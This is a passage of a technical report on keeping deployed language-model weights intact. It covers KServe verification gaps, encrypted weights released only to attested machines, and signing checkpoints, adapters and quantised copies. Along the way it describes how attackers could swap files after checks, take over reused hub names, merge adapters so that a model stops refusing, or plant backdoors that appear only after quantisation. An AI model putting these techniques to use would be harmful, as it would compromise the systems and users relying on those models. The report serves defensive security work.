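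Operators can't yet assume that KServe has this feature. Spolti's announcement of version 0.18, from April 2026, doesn't mention verification of model files, and the proposal was still under review in July. KServe has since released version 0.21.0 of its Python package, whose page lists the supported storage services but no verification feature. It is unclear whether the project has merged the proposal since July. An operator who wants to rely on the feature should deploy a deliberately altered model on a test cluster and confirm that the server doesn't start. Including verification in the specification isn't enough, because an older version of the initialiser might ignore it.

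### A file that changes after the check

After the initialiser verifies a model and exits, another container could replace a file on the shared volume before the server opens the weights. A person with permission to run commands inside the pod's containers could do the same, and on a persistent volume, so could another pod.

Mounting the volume read-only in the server's container prevents the server, or an intruder who has taken it over, from altering the files. But read-only access applies to each container separately, so a log collector in the same pod with a writable mount of the same volume can still change the model. The administrator therefore has to check every container's access, which an admission policy can do automatically because the pod's specification lists the mounts. Kliukovkin proposes mounting the model read-only in the server's container but trusts the other containers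 in the pod.

The model-validation operator has an option to keep the validation container running beside the server and verify the files again at a set interval, for example every ten minutes. According to Sigstore, the container logs a failed check and changes its readiness status, but keeps running. Kubernetes normally stops sending new requests to a pod that isn't ready, so the altered model would stop receiving them without anyone shutting it down.

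Repeated checks work best against changes that stay on the disk. The server reads the weights once and then works from memory. If an attacker replaces a file just before the server reads it and restores the original two minutes later, a brief check that runs every ten minutes has about a one-in-five chance of running while the altered file is there. If the check misses the replacement, every later check will succeed, although the server is still using the altered weights.

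Image volumes avoid most of this problem, because no container in the pod can write to them. For ordinary files on a local disk, IMA appraisal can close the one-minute gap. All of the Kubernetes checks are reliable only if the machine and its container runtime are trustworthy.

### A container that restarts without a new check

A model server may run for weeks and then crash, perhaps from running out of memory. The kubelet usually restarts only the failed container and keeps the pod. Kliukovkin notes that init containers don't run again in this case. The temporary volume also survives, so the server loads whatever files are on it at that point.

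This can lengthen the gap between check and use from a minute to weeks. Suppose the initialiser verifies a model on Monday, another container alters it on Wednesday and the server crashes on Friday. The server answers correctly until the crash and then restarts with the altered weights. An attacker who can send requests to the server may not have to wait for a crash, because an oversized request might be enough to cause one.

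A restart also skips any rules changed since the download. If the company withdrew the model on Thursday because of a backdoor, a server restarting on Friday would load it again from the local copy. A block list that only the initialiser checks wouldn't prevent this.

The simplest remedy is to replace the whole pod after a crash. The new pod goes through admission control, downloads the model and checks it again. This requires a full download if the model comes from object storage. Alternatively, each time the container starts, the server's start command can verify the files before launching the server. The command has to come from the container's image or another place that the other containers can't write to. The operator's repeated check would also detect the altered file at its next run, but by then the restarted server may have been answering requests for several minutes.

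Hashing the model again at every restart is slow, so a cluster may save the earlier result. Kliukovkin argues that KServe should attach any saved result to the digest, not the address. The files at an address such as `s3://models/chat/current` can change after they pass the check, which makes a record tied to the address unreliable. A record that a particular digest passed remains accurate, but the machine still has to verify that the files on its disk have that digest. The kernel's fs-verity feature could do this quickly if the saved record lists fs-verity digests alongside those in the manifest.

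### A model name with a new owner

A deployment may also rely on a name that has changed owners. Suppose a company called Acme publishes a model on a hub as `acme/chat-7b`, and hundreds of deployments load it from `hf://acme/chat-7b`. Acme later closes its account. If the hub lets someone else register the name "acme", the new owner can upload a different model under the old address. Security researchers call this namespace reuse.

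The next time a deployment adds a replica, the initialiser connects to the genuine hub over an encrypted connection and downloads the new owner's files. Admission control receives the same address it accepted last month. Nobody has to break into the hub or change a specification. If the server is set to run custom code that comes with a model, the new owner can also run programs on it. Replicas that started earlier still have Acme's model, so the two versions may serve customers at the same time.

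Model addresses without a fixed version are common. The sample configurations in Spolti's announcement, for example, identify models by organisation and model name, with no revision or digest. Naming a specific revision protects against routine updates, but the deployment still relies on the hub to return the right files for that revision. According to Kliukovkin, RFC 5789 doesn't yet handle changeable hub revisions well.

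A digest pin in enforce mode blocks the replacement files, but only if the pin was recorded before the change of owner. An engineer who adopts the model afterwards will record the digest of the wrong files. Even with a correct pin, new replicas can't start if Acme's original files have disappeared from the hub, which may have happened. A company can avoid this by keeping its own copy of each approved model and pointing its deployments there. It then depends on the hub only when it adopts a new model or version.

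A signature rule also helps, provided the new owner can't obtain the signing identity too. Keyless identities can include names that somebody else might register later. If Acme signed its models from a GitHub account called "acme" and also gave up that account, whoever registered that name next might be able to recreate the repository and workflow and sign under the same identity. An identity based on an email address has the same weakness if the company lets its domain expire. A change of owner doesn't affect a pinned digest.

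## Releasing decryption keys only to machines that prove their state

A measurement can keep a model from loading if the server needs something, usually a key to decrypt the weights, that another party releases only if the measurement is correct. The owner encrypts the weights, and a key service on another machine checks evidence of the server's firmware and software before sending the key. A server with the wrong software can still start and download the files, but it can't decrypt them.

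An intruder who takes over an ordinary Kubernetes machine can skip the storage initialiser's check or turn off IMA appraisal. With key release, a different machine makes the decision, and an intruder who doesn't send it the evidence doesn't get the key.

### Protected memory and authenticated encryption

On an ordinary server, an administrator could copy the key from memory once it arrived. Key-release designs therefore send the key to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the processor isolates and usually encrypts, so that even the host's operating system can't read it. The hardware can also sign a report on the software the TEE started with. Many current TEEs hold a whole virtual machine.

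Authenticated encryption hides data and also detects changes to it. AES-GCM, a common form, takes a key *K*, a number *N* that must never repeat under the same key, the plaintext *P*, and optional associated data *A*, which stays readable but which nobody can change unnoticed. It produces a ciphertext *C* and a short tag *T*:

- Encrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *P*) = (*C*, *T*)
- Decrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) = *P*, or an error

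If someone without the key alters the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches, and the program gets an error instead of the weights.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes in one operation, so a 140-gigabyte model needs at least three pieces. Smaller pieces are better because a program shouldn't use any part of a piece until it has checked that piece's tag. Splitting the model into 64-mebibyte pieces produces 2,087 of them, and their 16-byte tags add only 33 kilobytes in total. Each piece's associated data should include its position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the pieces or drop the last few, and the remaining tags would still match.

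### From encrypted weights to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how a TEE obtains the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a fresh random number. Together they give this sequence:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the ciphertext in ordinary storage. The key service holds the data key, or a second key that decrypts it.
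2. The TEE starts, and the machine measures its firmware and software.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the TEE creates a temporary key pair.
4. The hardware signs the measurements, the random number and the temporary public key. This is an attestation of the machine's state.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware vendor's certificates and compares the measurements with its reference values.
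6. If they match, the key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the TEE.
7. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights. If someone altered the ciphertext, decryption fails.

As with a TPM quote, the random number prevents the reuse of old evidence. The signed evidence includes the temporary public key because all this traffic passes through the untrusted host. If the evidence didn't include this key, an intruder could forward a genuine TEE's evidence with their own public key, and the key service would encrypt the data key for the intruder.

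The weights end up in the accelerator, so the verifier needs evidence from the accelerator as well as the main processor. According to Intel, a graphics processor's trusted execution environment relies on the main processor's to establish trust in the graphics processor and to manage the data that passes between them. Evidence from the graphics processor alone is therefore weaker than evidence from both.

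A match also shows only that the server started with the expected software. If an attacker has compromised the build environment, the reference value may describe a malicious image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds, in which several parties build the software from the same source and compare the results. The measurement must also cover everything that affects the model's output. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system emphasised gaps in measurement, and lists feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments among the things to measure. If an unmeasured argument determines which template the server uses, an attacker can change the template and the server will still receive the key.

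The sequence also depends on the hardware. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a chip's attestation key, or can certify a new one, could produce valid evidence for any software. People with physical access may also be able to extract keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory. This matters most when the model's owner distrusts the hosting company, because that company has physical access to the machines.

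### How MITRE's draft turns evidence into a verdict

A server can change after it starts, so Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, propose collecting evidence of its state for as long as the server runs, by default every 60 seconds. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, published this public review draft, dated May 2026, with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary.

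The framework has three layers of evidence:

| Layer | Main evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Signed hardware reports, firmware versions, start-up measurements | Pass or fail |
| Image | Digests and signatures of container images, IMA's list of software loaded at start-up, model signatures | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | State of the kernel, programs started later, network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

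A failure in any layer makes the overall verdict a failure, so a machine with genuine hardware and the right container images still fails if its kernel has an unauthorised module. If no layer fails but one gives an alert, the machine keeps its access and the operator gets a warning. An operator can adjust what counts as a failure within a layer, but not how the verdicts combine.

For a machine with several graphics processors, the draft requires a report from each one, and the whole machine fails if any report fails. The random numbers for the main processor and the graphics processors come from the same inputs, so nobody can combine one machine's evidence with another's.

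The draft lets operators start with the platform layer and add the others later, and an inactive layer doesn't affect the verdict. A machine that reports only on its platform can therefore pass whatever software it runs. Spina and colleagues require each machine to disclose its active layers, and an automatic rule for releasing keys should check that list as well as the verdict.

The framework treats a model's files differently depending on what they do. IMA hashes executable code and settings such as system prompts and filter rules. Weights count as data and are protected by authenticated encryption instead, because Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at start-up too slow. A separate control requires the publisher to sign a manifest of the weights, tokeniser and configuration. IMA may miss Python code that a server loads while running, so the draft recommends monitoring the server's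 behaviour.

Spina and colleagues say that authenticated encryption gives "equivalent integrity assurance" to hashing the weights. That is reasonable for an attacker who can change files in a bucket but doesn't have the key, but not for one who has it, which is one reason to keep the signed manifest. The framework is a specification without test results, and its open-source reference implementation is future work, so it is unclear how often healthy machines would fail its checks.

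### Who holds the keys

NVIDIA's reference architecture, last updated in June 2026, is for a company that wants to run another company's proprietary model on its own Kubernetes cluster. Each pod runs inside a small confidential virtual machine. Trustee, which NVIDIA describes as three cooperating services, verifies the pod's evidence, stores the reference values and releases the decryption key.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider supplies the encrypted model and decides who may run it. A key-release authority manages the reference values and the key service, and releases keys under the provider's policy. The company that runs the cluster provides machines, storage and networking but never receives the key or the decrypted weights. It can still stop the model by deleting the pod or blocking the network.

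Who controls key release therefore matters. NVIDIA says the architecture doesn't protect against a compromised key-release administrator. In NVIDIA's related design for virtual machines, the model provider puts its keys and release policy in an on-premises key service. If the customer's staff can administer that service, they may be able to change the policy and obtain the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic deal mainly with models hosted by a service provider. They compare three places to run the key service, two of them under the model owner's direct control. The most convenient option is the cloud provider's key service, but the provider then technically has access to the keys, and an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the key-release policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids depending on the cloud provider, but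 the owner must then protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and correctly verify the evidence of a machine's state. A mistake in any of these could expose the model.

The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively require this. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service must keep running to preserve its keys. A restart could make the encrypted weights unreadable unless another protected copy of the key exists.

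| Design | Who holds the key | Who else might obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Kubernetes | Key-release authority, under the model provider's policy | A compromised key-release administrator |
| MITRE | Cloud key service | The cloud provider, or whoever can change the release policy |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, cloud service | Model owner's cloud account | The cloud provider, or an attacker with the owner's administrator account |
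| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, owner's machine | Model owner | An attacker who compromises that machine |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, inside the TEE | The TEE | An attacker who exploits a flaw in the TEE or its software |

Anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the model, so a second person should approve changes to the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

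### Why encrypted weights still need a signature

Key release keeps unverified machines from decrypting a model, but it doesn't necessarily control which models a verified machine loads. If the server's software also accepts unencrypted weights, an attacker can put an unencrypted model in the storage bucket, and the server will load it without a key. To prevent this, the software has to refuse unencrypted weights, and the measurement has to cover the setting that makes it refuse them.

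Even then, successful decryption shows only that someone with the key produced the ciphertext. Authenticated encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so every server that can read the weights can also encrypt new ones that decrypt correctly. Suppose 50 servers share a data key and an attacker takes over the software on one of them. If that server can also write to the storage bucket, the attacker can alter the weights, encrypt them again and replace the originals. The other 49 servers will decrypt the altered weights without an error.

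A digital signature prevents this, because the servers hold only the public key. The following table compares decryption alone with decryption followed by a check of the signed manifest:

| What the server receives | Decryption alone | With a signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights altered without the key | Refused | Refused |
| Altered weights, encrypted again with the key | Accepted | Refused |
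| The red team's model, encrypted with the same key | Accepted | Refused if the rule names the expected model |
| An older release, encrypted with the same key | Accepted | Refused if the rule names the expected version |
| Correct weights with an altered, unencrypted template | Accepted | Refused if the manifest covers the template |

Two encryption practices can narrow some of these gaps. If each version has its own key, the owner can stop releasing the key for version 3 when version 4 comes out. The owner could also put the model's name and version in the associated data. A server that expects version 4 would then fail to decrypt version 3, as long as the expected version comes from a measured setting. Neither practice shows that anyone tested or approved the model, because a job that encrypts whatever files it receives will also encrypt a poisoned model.

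The measurement of the server's software doesn't identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with many models and contains no model secrets. The measurement could therefore be the same for an approved model and a rejected one, and the verifier needs separate evidence about the model to distinguish them.

The loading program can decrypt the weights, compute their digests as it goes, and compare them with a signed manifest before the model starts answering requests. An attacker who removes the comparison also changes the program's measurement, so the key service withholds the key. This makes the signature check much harder to bypass than one that depends on a Kubernetes label.

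The manifest should contain digests such as SHA-256 rather than AES-GCM tags, because someone with the AES-GCM key can construct different ciphertexts with the same tag. Spina and colleagues require both encryption and a signed manifest but don't specify when the machine should compare the decrypted weights with the manifest. Without that comparison, a valid signature on the manifest doesn't prove that the weights in memory match it.

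For NVIDIA's architecture, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists both a signed container image and model encryption. The image's signature covers the serving software, so an operator who wants evidence of the model's origin still needs a signature on the model files.

### When a machine fails after receiving the key

Suppose a server passes its checks, receives the key and loads the model. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the server to start an unauthorised program, the launch measurement will still show the software the server started with. Gloria Z explains that a compromised kernel could replace programs or settings after launch without changing that measurement.

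Under the MITRE framework, the next collection of evidence should detect the new program if the operator has turned on runtime monitoring and treats the program as a failure. The key service then refuses further requests from the machine. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it in place. The replacement has to pass all the checks itself and can't inherit the old machine's permissions.

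Their claim that a workload whose keys are revoked "effectively becomes inert" is true of a server that has to contact the key service for each new piece of data. But a model server usually decrypts its weights once and keeps them in memory. Revoking access at the key service doesn't erase those weights or any data key the server has kept, so the server can continue answering requests until someone shuts it down or cuts off its traffic.

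In the MITRE draft, an operator can give a server short-lived credentials that it needs to prove its identity to other services and can renew only while it passes its checks. The recommended lifetime is at most two to three times the interval between checks. With checks every 60 seconds and credentials that last 180 seconds, an altered server could keep working for up to 60 seconds before detection and another 180 seconds afterwards, answering up to 4,800 requests at 20 per second. Cancelling the credentials on detection would reduce this to about 1,200, if every service that receives them learns of the cancellation immediately.

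The same method works for open-weight models, which anyone can download without a key. A server may be able to load an altered copy, but it can't join the production service without a credential. This protects customers from the altered model's answers, though it doesn't stop a malicious file from running code on the machine.

An attacker might also try to stop the monitoring. The draft treats missing evidence as a failure after twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds by default. A network fault can therefore make a healthy server lose access too.

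Key release can stop a restarted server from reloading a model that the owner has since withdrawn. A restarted container normally skips the download check, but a server that has lost its key must prove its state again to get it back. This works only if the restart clears the key and no decrypted copy remains on disk. Restarting one container inside a confidential virtual machine may leave both the key and a decrypted copy in place.

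After a break-in, the owner should assume that the attacker has copied the data key. If the owner encrypts the weights with a new key and makes every server reject the old one, the attacker can't use the old key to plant altered weights. This doesn't recover weights that the attacker has already copied.

The owner also has to remove the flawed software's measurement from the list of reference values. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass the check, receive the new key and exploit the same flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

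## Checkpoints, fine-tunes and quantised copies: signing files that keep changing

A gate for finished releases works because somebody tests the files and records a reference value before any machine loads them. There is no time for that during training. Suppose a job trains a model of seven billion parameters for 30 days on 64 worker processes and saves a checkpoint every three hours. It writes 240 checkpoints of 98 gigabytes each, or 15,360 files if each worker writes one per checkpoint. Nobody knows a file's digest until the job has written it, and after a crash the job may need that file within minutes. If the job's specification pinned checkpoints by digest, somebody would have to edit it eight times a day.

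Models also change after training, when teams fine-tune them, attach adapters and make quantised copies. The original signature doesn't cover the new bytes. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that a production system may have to verify dozens of model variants a day. They also point out that most signing tools treat a model as one block, which the publisher must sign again after any change.

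Automatic signing keeps up with how often these files change, but if a file hasn't been tested, the signature shows only where it came from, not that anyone has approved it.

### Saving and resuming a sharded checkpoint

In a sharded checkpoint, each worker writes one piece, or shard. Like a model's other files, the shards need a common manifest. Without one, an attacker could combine shards from different saves. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on attacks against add-on memory for language models, includes a program that checks every shard against a signed manifest before loading.

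A training job could build such a manifest at each save:

1. Each worker writes its shard under a temporary name and computes the digest as it writes.
2. One worker collects the digests and waits until it has all 64.
3. That worker writes a manifest with the run's name, the training step and the digests.
4. The job gives the shards their final names.

When the job resumes, it ignores any checkpoint without a complete manifest. If a machine crashed during a save, the job goes back to the previous checkpoint and repeats the three hours of training since then. The job may also restart on fewer machines, and a worker then reads parts of several shards. Every worker therefore needs the whole manifest, not just the digest of the shard it wrote.

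### Who vouches for the manifest

The training job can itself sign the manifest. Sigstore recommends that the job obtain a short-lived certificate in its own name. It also envisages frameworks that sign automatically whenever a developer's code saves a model. For checkpoints, the job would request a new certificate at every save. If the certificate service is down, the job should keep the checkpoint, continue training and sign later, because it is enough to refuse unsigned checkpoints when a job tries to resume from them.

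Signing each checkpoint with the job's identity stops anyone who can write to the storage but can't sign as the job, such as the interns who altered each other's checkpoints. But each run needs its own identity, because if all of a team's jobs share one, any of them can sign checkpoints for the others.

Spoczynski and Melara's sample code for a job that signs checkpoints as it saves them leaves three gaps. The code saves the checkpoint, reads the file back from disk, hashes it and signs the hash. If somebody alters the file between the save and the read, the job signs the altered version. The code records the training step but passes only the hash to the signing function, so somebody could relabel step 8,000 as step 12,000 without invalidating the signature. It also reads the private key from a file, which an intruder on the machine could copy.

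A compromised job can sign anything in its own name, including a different model or a new version of a checkpoint it saved last week. In the second case, a signature log would hold two entries for the same training step, which helps only if somebody checks for duplicates.

Alternatively, a separate service can record the manifest when a checkpoint is saved and check the files against it when the job resumes. In this report's terms, the service measures first and appraises later. The job then has no signing key for an attacker to steal. If the service accepts one manifest per step and never changes it, a compromised job can't replace an earlier checkpoint. The service also tracks which checkpoint is the latest, so it can reject an older one. Engineers who return to an older checkpoint on purpose, for example because training became unstable, would have to authorise it.

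However, the service can't check whether the weights are what they should be. If a compromised job alters them just before a save, the service will record the altered version. Jobs also depend on the service being up, because a job that crashes during an outage has to wait for the service to return.

Signing only promoted checkpoints, the few that a team selects for release or other use outside the run, takes the least work. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype close to this. When fine-tuning ends, it hashes the checkpoint, signs the hash under a temporary identity from the build system, and logs the model version, dataset and time. Before then, anyone with write access to the storage can alter a checkpoint, and the job will resume from it. The promoted model then inherits the alteration and receives a valid signature, unless tests before promotion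 reveal the problem.

| What happens | Job signs | Service records | Only promoted checkpoints signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters a stored checkpoint | Refused at resume | Refused at resume | Loads |
| An outsider presents an older checkpoint as the latest | Loads, unless the job knows which step to expect | Refused at resume | Loads |
| A compromised job replaces a checkpoint it saved earlier | Loads with a new signature | Refused at resume | Loads |
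| A compromised job alters the weights before saving | Loads | Loads | Loads, and may later gain a signature |

The case in the last row is worse if the checkpoint is a pickle file. An intruder in the job can hide code in the next checkpoint, and that code will run if staff stop the job and restart it from that checkpoint on a clean machine. None of the three arrangements would stop this. Saving both the weights and the optimiser state without pickle prevents this attack.

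### Re-running part of the training

Checking that a training job was run as claimed requires repeating some of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes a way to avoid repeating all of it. It divides training into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the person training the model saves the starting weights, optimiser state, final weights and a list of the data used. After each pass through the training data, they build a hash tree over these checkpoints and record its root on a shared ledger.

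A random draw picks the segments a verifier will check only after that, so a cheat can't prepare just those. The trainer can delete the rest, which limits storage to one pass's checkpoints plus the drawn segments. For each drawn segment, the verifier restores the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded final weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

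Like Cankaya's random checks, checking a sample of segments works better against widespread cheating than against a single change. If a run has 1,000 segments and one is false, checking 50 gives a 5% chance of finding it. The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, or an intruder could alter them in between.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses the related problem of linking a final checkpoint to the run that supposedly produced it. Its method also relies on random checks, so it can miss a substitution that each check has only a small chance of exposing. A digest recorded at the end of training would expose that substitution every time, provided the training job reported the true digest.

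### Approving a base model and its adapter together

An adapter has no behaviour of its own, because the server adds its contribution to the base model's weights. A test result therefore applies to the combination of adapter and base. If the operator replaces the base with a newer version of the same size, the adapter will usually load without an error, but nobody has tested the new combination.

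Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often merge and deploy them after a quick sanity check at most, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Examining the file can't replace testing. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hidden behaviour is hard to see in LoRA weights, and that detecting backdoors spread by merging adapters is still an open problem.

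Suppose a company approves a base model and two adapters, one for summarising support tickets and one for writing database queries. Testers tried each adapter separately with the base. One test was a request that the model should refuse, and in this simplified example it refuses whenever an internal score is above zero:

- Base alone: 3, so it refuses.
- Base with the support adapter: 3 − 2 = 1, so it refuses.
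- Base with the query adapter: 3 − 2 = 1, so it refuses.
- Base with both: 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so it answers.

Both adapters passed their tests. If a build job later merges them into the base, the resulting model answers the request, even though the company approved every file that went into it. In a real network the adapters' effects don't simply add up, so the combined behaviour is even harder to predict from separate tests.

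| What the server loads | Gate that approves files separately | Gate that approves combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Base with support adapter | Accepted | Accepted |
| Base with query adapter | Accepted | Accepted |
| Base with both adapters | Accepted | Refused until tested |
| Approved 4-bit copy of the base with support adapter | Accepted | Refused until tested |

An approval should list the digests of the base model and every adapter, along with the scale factor that sets how strongly each adapter acts. The manifest in *BadEngram* does part of this by tying a separate memory file to its base version. The company need only test the combinations it plans to deploy. Approving every possible combination isn't realistic, since ten adapters and a single base can form 1,024 of them, counting the base on its own.

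The last row of the table matters because a malicious adapter can behave well with a full-precision base and make wrong decisions once the operator quantises that base, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed. The paper proposes testing the adapter with both versions of the base and comparing its decisions with the correct answers. The adapter fails if quantisation introduces more new errors than the operator allows. The operator repeats the test whenever the quantisation settings change.

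### Adapters that arrive while the server is running

Approving combinations of base model and adapter is useful only if the gate checks the adapter. According to its documentation, vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, can load an adapter on request while it is running if an administrator has turned on `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. By then the init container that verified the base model has finished, and admission control has checked only a specification that permits such requests.

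The request can name a file that isn't yet on the machine. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes plug-ins that find adapters on demand in a local folder or on the Hugging Face Hub, and operators can write their own for other sources. vLLM's documentation warns against loading adapters at run time in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

The simplest protection for a server that doesn't need new adapters is an admission policy that rejects any pod that switches the setting on. But some platforms depend on the setting. AIBrix, a Kubernetes platform, lists it as required for its adapter feature in its documentation, *Lora Dynamic Loading*. In NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, the equivalent interface is off by default, according to *LoRA Adapters*.

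IMA can check an adapter that arrives late, because the kernel appraises a file whenever a program opens it. But Dynamo's default folder for downloaded adapters is in the user's home directory, which a rule for a separate model filesystem wouldn't cover. Even if the operator moves the folder onto that filesystem, IMA checks each file separately and can't determine which base model the server will combine the adapter with.

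A loading service can enforce approved combinations of adapter, base model and precision. It receives the digest of the wanted adapter, looks up which base the server is running and at what precision, and searches for an approval of that combination. If it finds one, it downloads the adapter, checks the file against the digest, puts it in a folder that only the service can write to, and asks the server to load it. Network rules must block load requests from everyone else, and the operator must disable any plug-in that fetches adapters by itself.

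### Can anyone rebuild a quantised copy?

In principle, someone could check a quantised copy by quantising the original again and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) examined whether publishers disclose enough to make this possible.

The researchers studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers and servers. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model weights. For each repository, they looked for the original weights, the quantising program's version and build environment, and any calibration file. The calibration file, or imatrix, holds statistics from running the model on sample text, which the quantising program uses to decide where accuracy matters most.

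None of the 198 repositories recorded everything the study's protocol required, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Nineteen repositories named the llama.cpp release in their descriptions, but none gave the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings. This result measures what publishers disclose. Many of the files may still be possible to rebuild, because the weights and any calibration file were obtainable for up to 148 repositories.

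The floating-point settings matter because quantisation divides the weights into blocks and stores each block as small whole numbers and a scale. Each weight is roughly its number multiplied by the scale. The program searches for the scale with the smallest error, and rounding can change which of two close candidates it picks. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, which is called floating-point contraction, it gets 0.0001. Compilers differ in whether they do this, so two honest people can produce different files from the same weights.

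Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by a publisher who discloses more than most, and compared only the weights. Whether the weights matched depended mostly on two details missing from the descriptions: the contraction setting and the recipe, meaning the precision of each tensor. The recipe mattered because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard "4-bit" preset does. The recipe can be read from the finished file.

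| Files | From the description alone | With both details, x86 processor | With both details, arm64 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three newer models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three newer models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Older model, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Older model, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless. In each file, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processors store as different bytes with the same meaning. The older 4-bit file matched none of the six configurations tested, probably because that llama.cpp release tailors its code to the processor it is compiled on.

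The calibration file also has to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's. The typical difference was only about five parts in 100,000, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

Most of this is easy to fix for new files. Turning contraction off made the tested 4-bit files identical on both processors, and a standard measure of the model's errors rose by only 0.06%, within the margin of error. The llama.cpp maintainers had not yet accepted the change in September 2026.

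### A valid signature on an unfaithful copy

The publisher of a quantised copy can sign it, and the signature shows who published those bytes but not whether they came from the signed original. The copy and the original usually have different publishers, and someone who plants a backdoor while quantising can still sign the result.

A copy can be verified only by rebuilding it, and only if honest rebuilds produce identical files. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from an attack or from a different compiler. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistical checks could distinguish the two. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million scattered changes of the smallest possible size could pass as ordinary variation. A targeted change to a single word's entry passed all their checks, even though it made the model choose a different next word on two test prompts. An exact comparison of digests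 would have detected both kinds of change.

Even an exact match leaves several things unchecked:

- **The original weights.** Somebody can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after honest quantisation. The rebuilt copy will match and be equally harmful.
- **The calibration file.** A manifest can fix which file the publisher used, but the publisher may have chosen it to cause harm.
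- **The template and tokeniser.** GGUF stores them in the same file as the weights, and a rebuild simply copies them.
- **The conversion before quantisation.** Publishers first convert the developer's checkpoint to GGUF at higher precision. Liu and Tsai reproduced this step exactly, but for only one repository.

They also didn't test methods that quantise on graphics processors. A quantised copy therefore needs its own behavioural tests, whether or not anyone can rebuild it.

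A company with the original weights can quantise the model itself instead of relying on a stranger's copy. It can run the job on two separately managed machines with the same program, settings and processor type, and sign the result only if the digests match. An intruder would then have to compromise both machines in the same way to get a tampered file signed.

### What hash trees and lineage statements would add

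Spoczynski and Melara propose a hash tree over a model's components, which can reduce the work of signing a model that changes only in part. A fine-tune requires new hashes only for the altered components and the branches above them. If fine-tuning changes two of 32 equal layers, the signer needs to hash only about a sixteenth of the weights and sign the new root. The tree also shows which layers changed, so a reviewer can spot a fine-tune that altered more than its maker said. If the base model and an adapter form two branches of one tree, a single root identifies the combination.

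The saving disappears during ordinary training because nearly every weight changes at each step. It also requires assurance that the other parts on the machine are unchanged, so a server that downloads the whole model again has to hash all of it. The paper gives few measurements, so the benefit in practice is uncertain.

Lineage statements record how one file descends from another. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format in which each signed statement contains the hash of the previous one. The chain runs from the training data to the weights, then to any quantised copy, the deployment and each answer. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The first version was due to expire on 2 October 2026, but Liu and Tsai cite a second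 version from August.

For a quantised copy, the March version records the digests of the original, the copy and the quantising program. It also gives the largest and average squared error for each layer, so that a checker can reject a copy with unusually large errors. The publisher would therefore have to sign a specific claim about which original the copy came from, so anyone who later disproved it would have evidence against the publisher. When a developer withdraws a model, operators could also search for copies made from it.

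The claim may still be false, and a small targeted change can stay within the error limits. Liu and Tsai add that the draft doesn't require the calibration file or a description of the build environment, so a checker may not be able to rebuild the copy. Adding both would let a checker test the statement.

For a training run, each checkpoint's statement could include the digest of the checkpoint before it. A compromised job could still sign altered weights, but once investigators knew when the break-in began, they could discard every checkpoint that descended from that point. Adapters need a more flexible format, because each statement in Sharif's March version refers to only one predecessor, and a model merged from a base and two adapters has three.

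## What each gate costs in time, outages and labour

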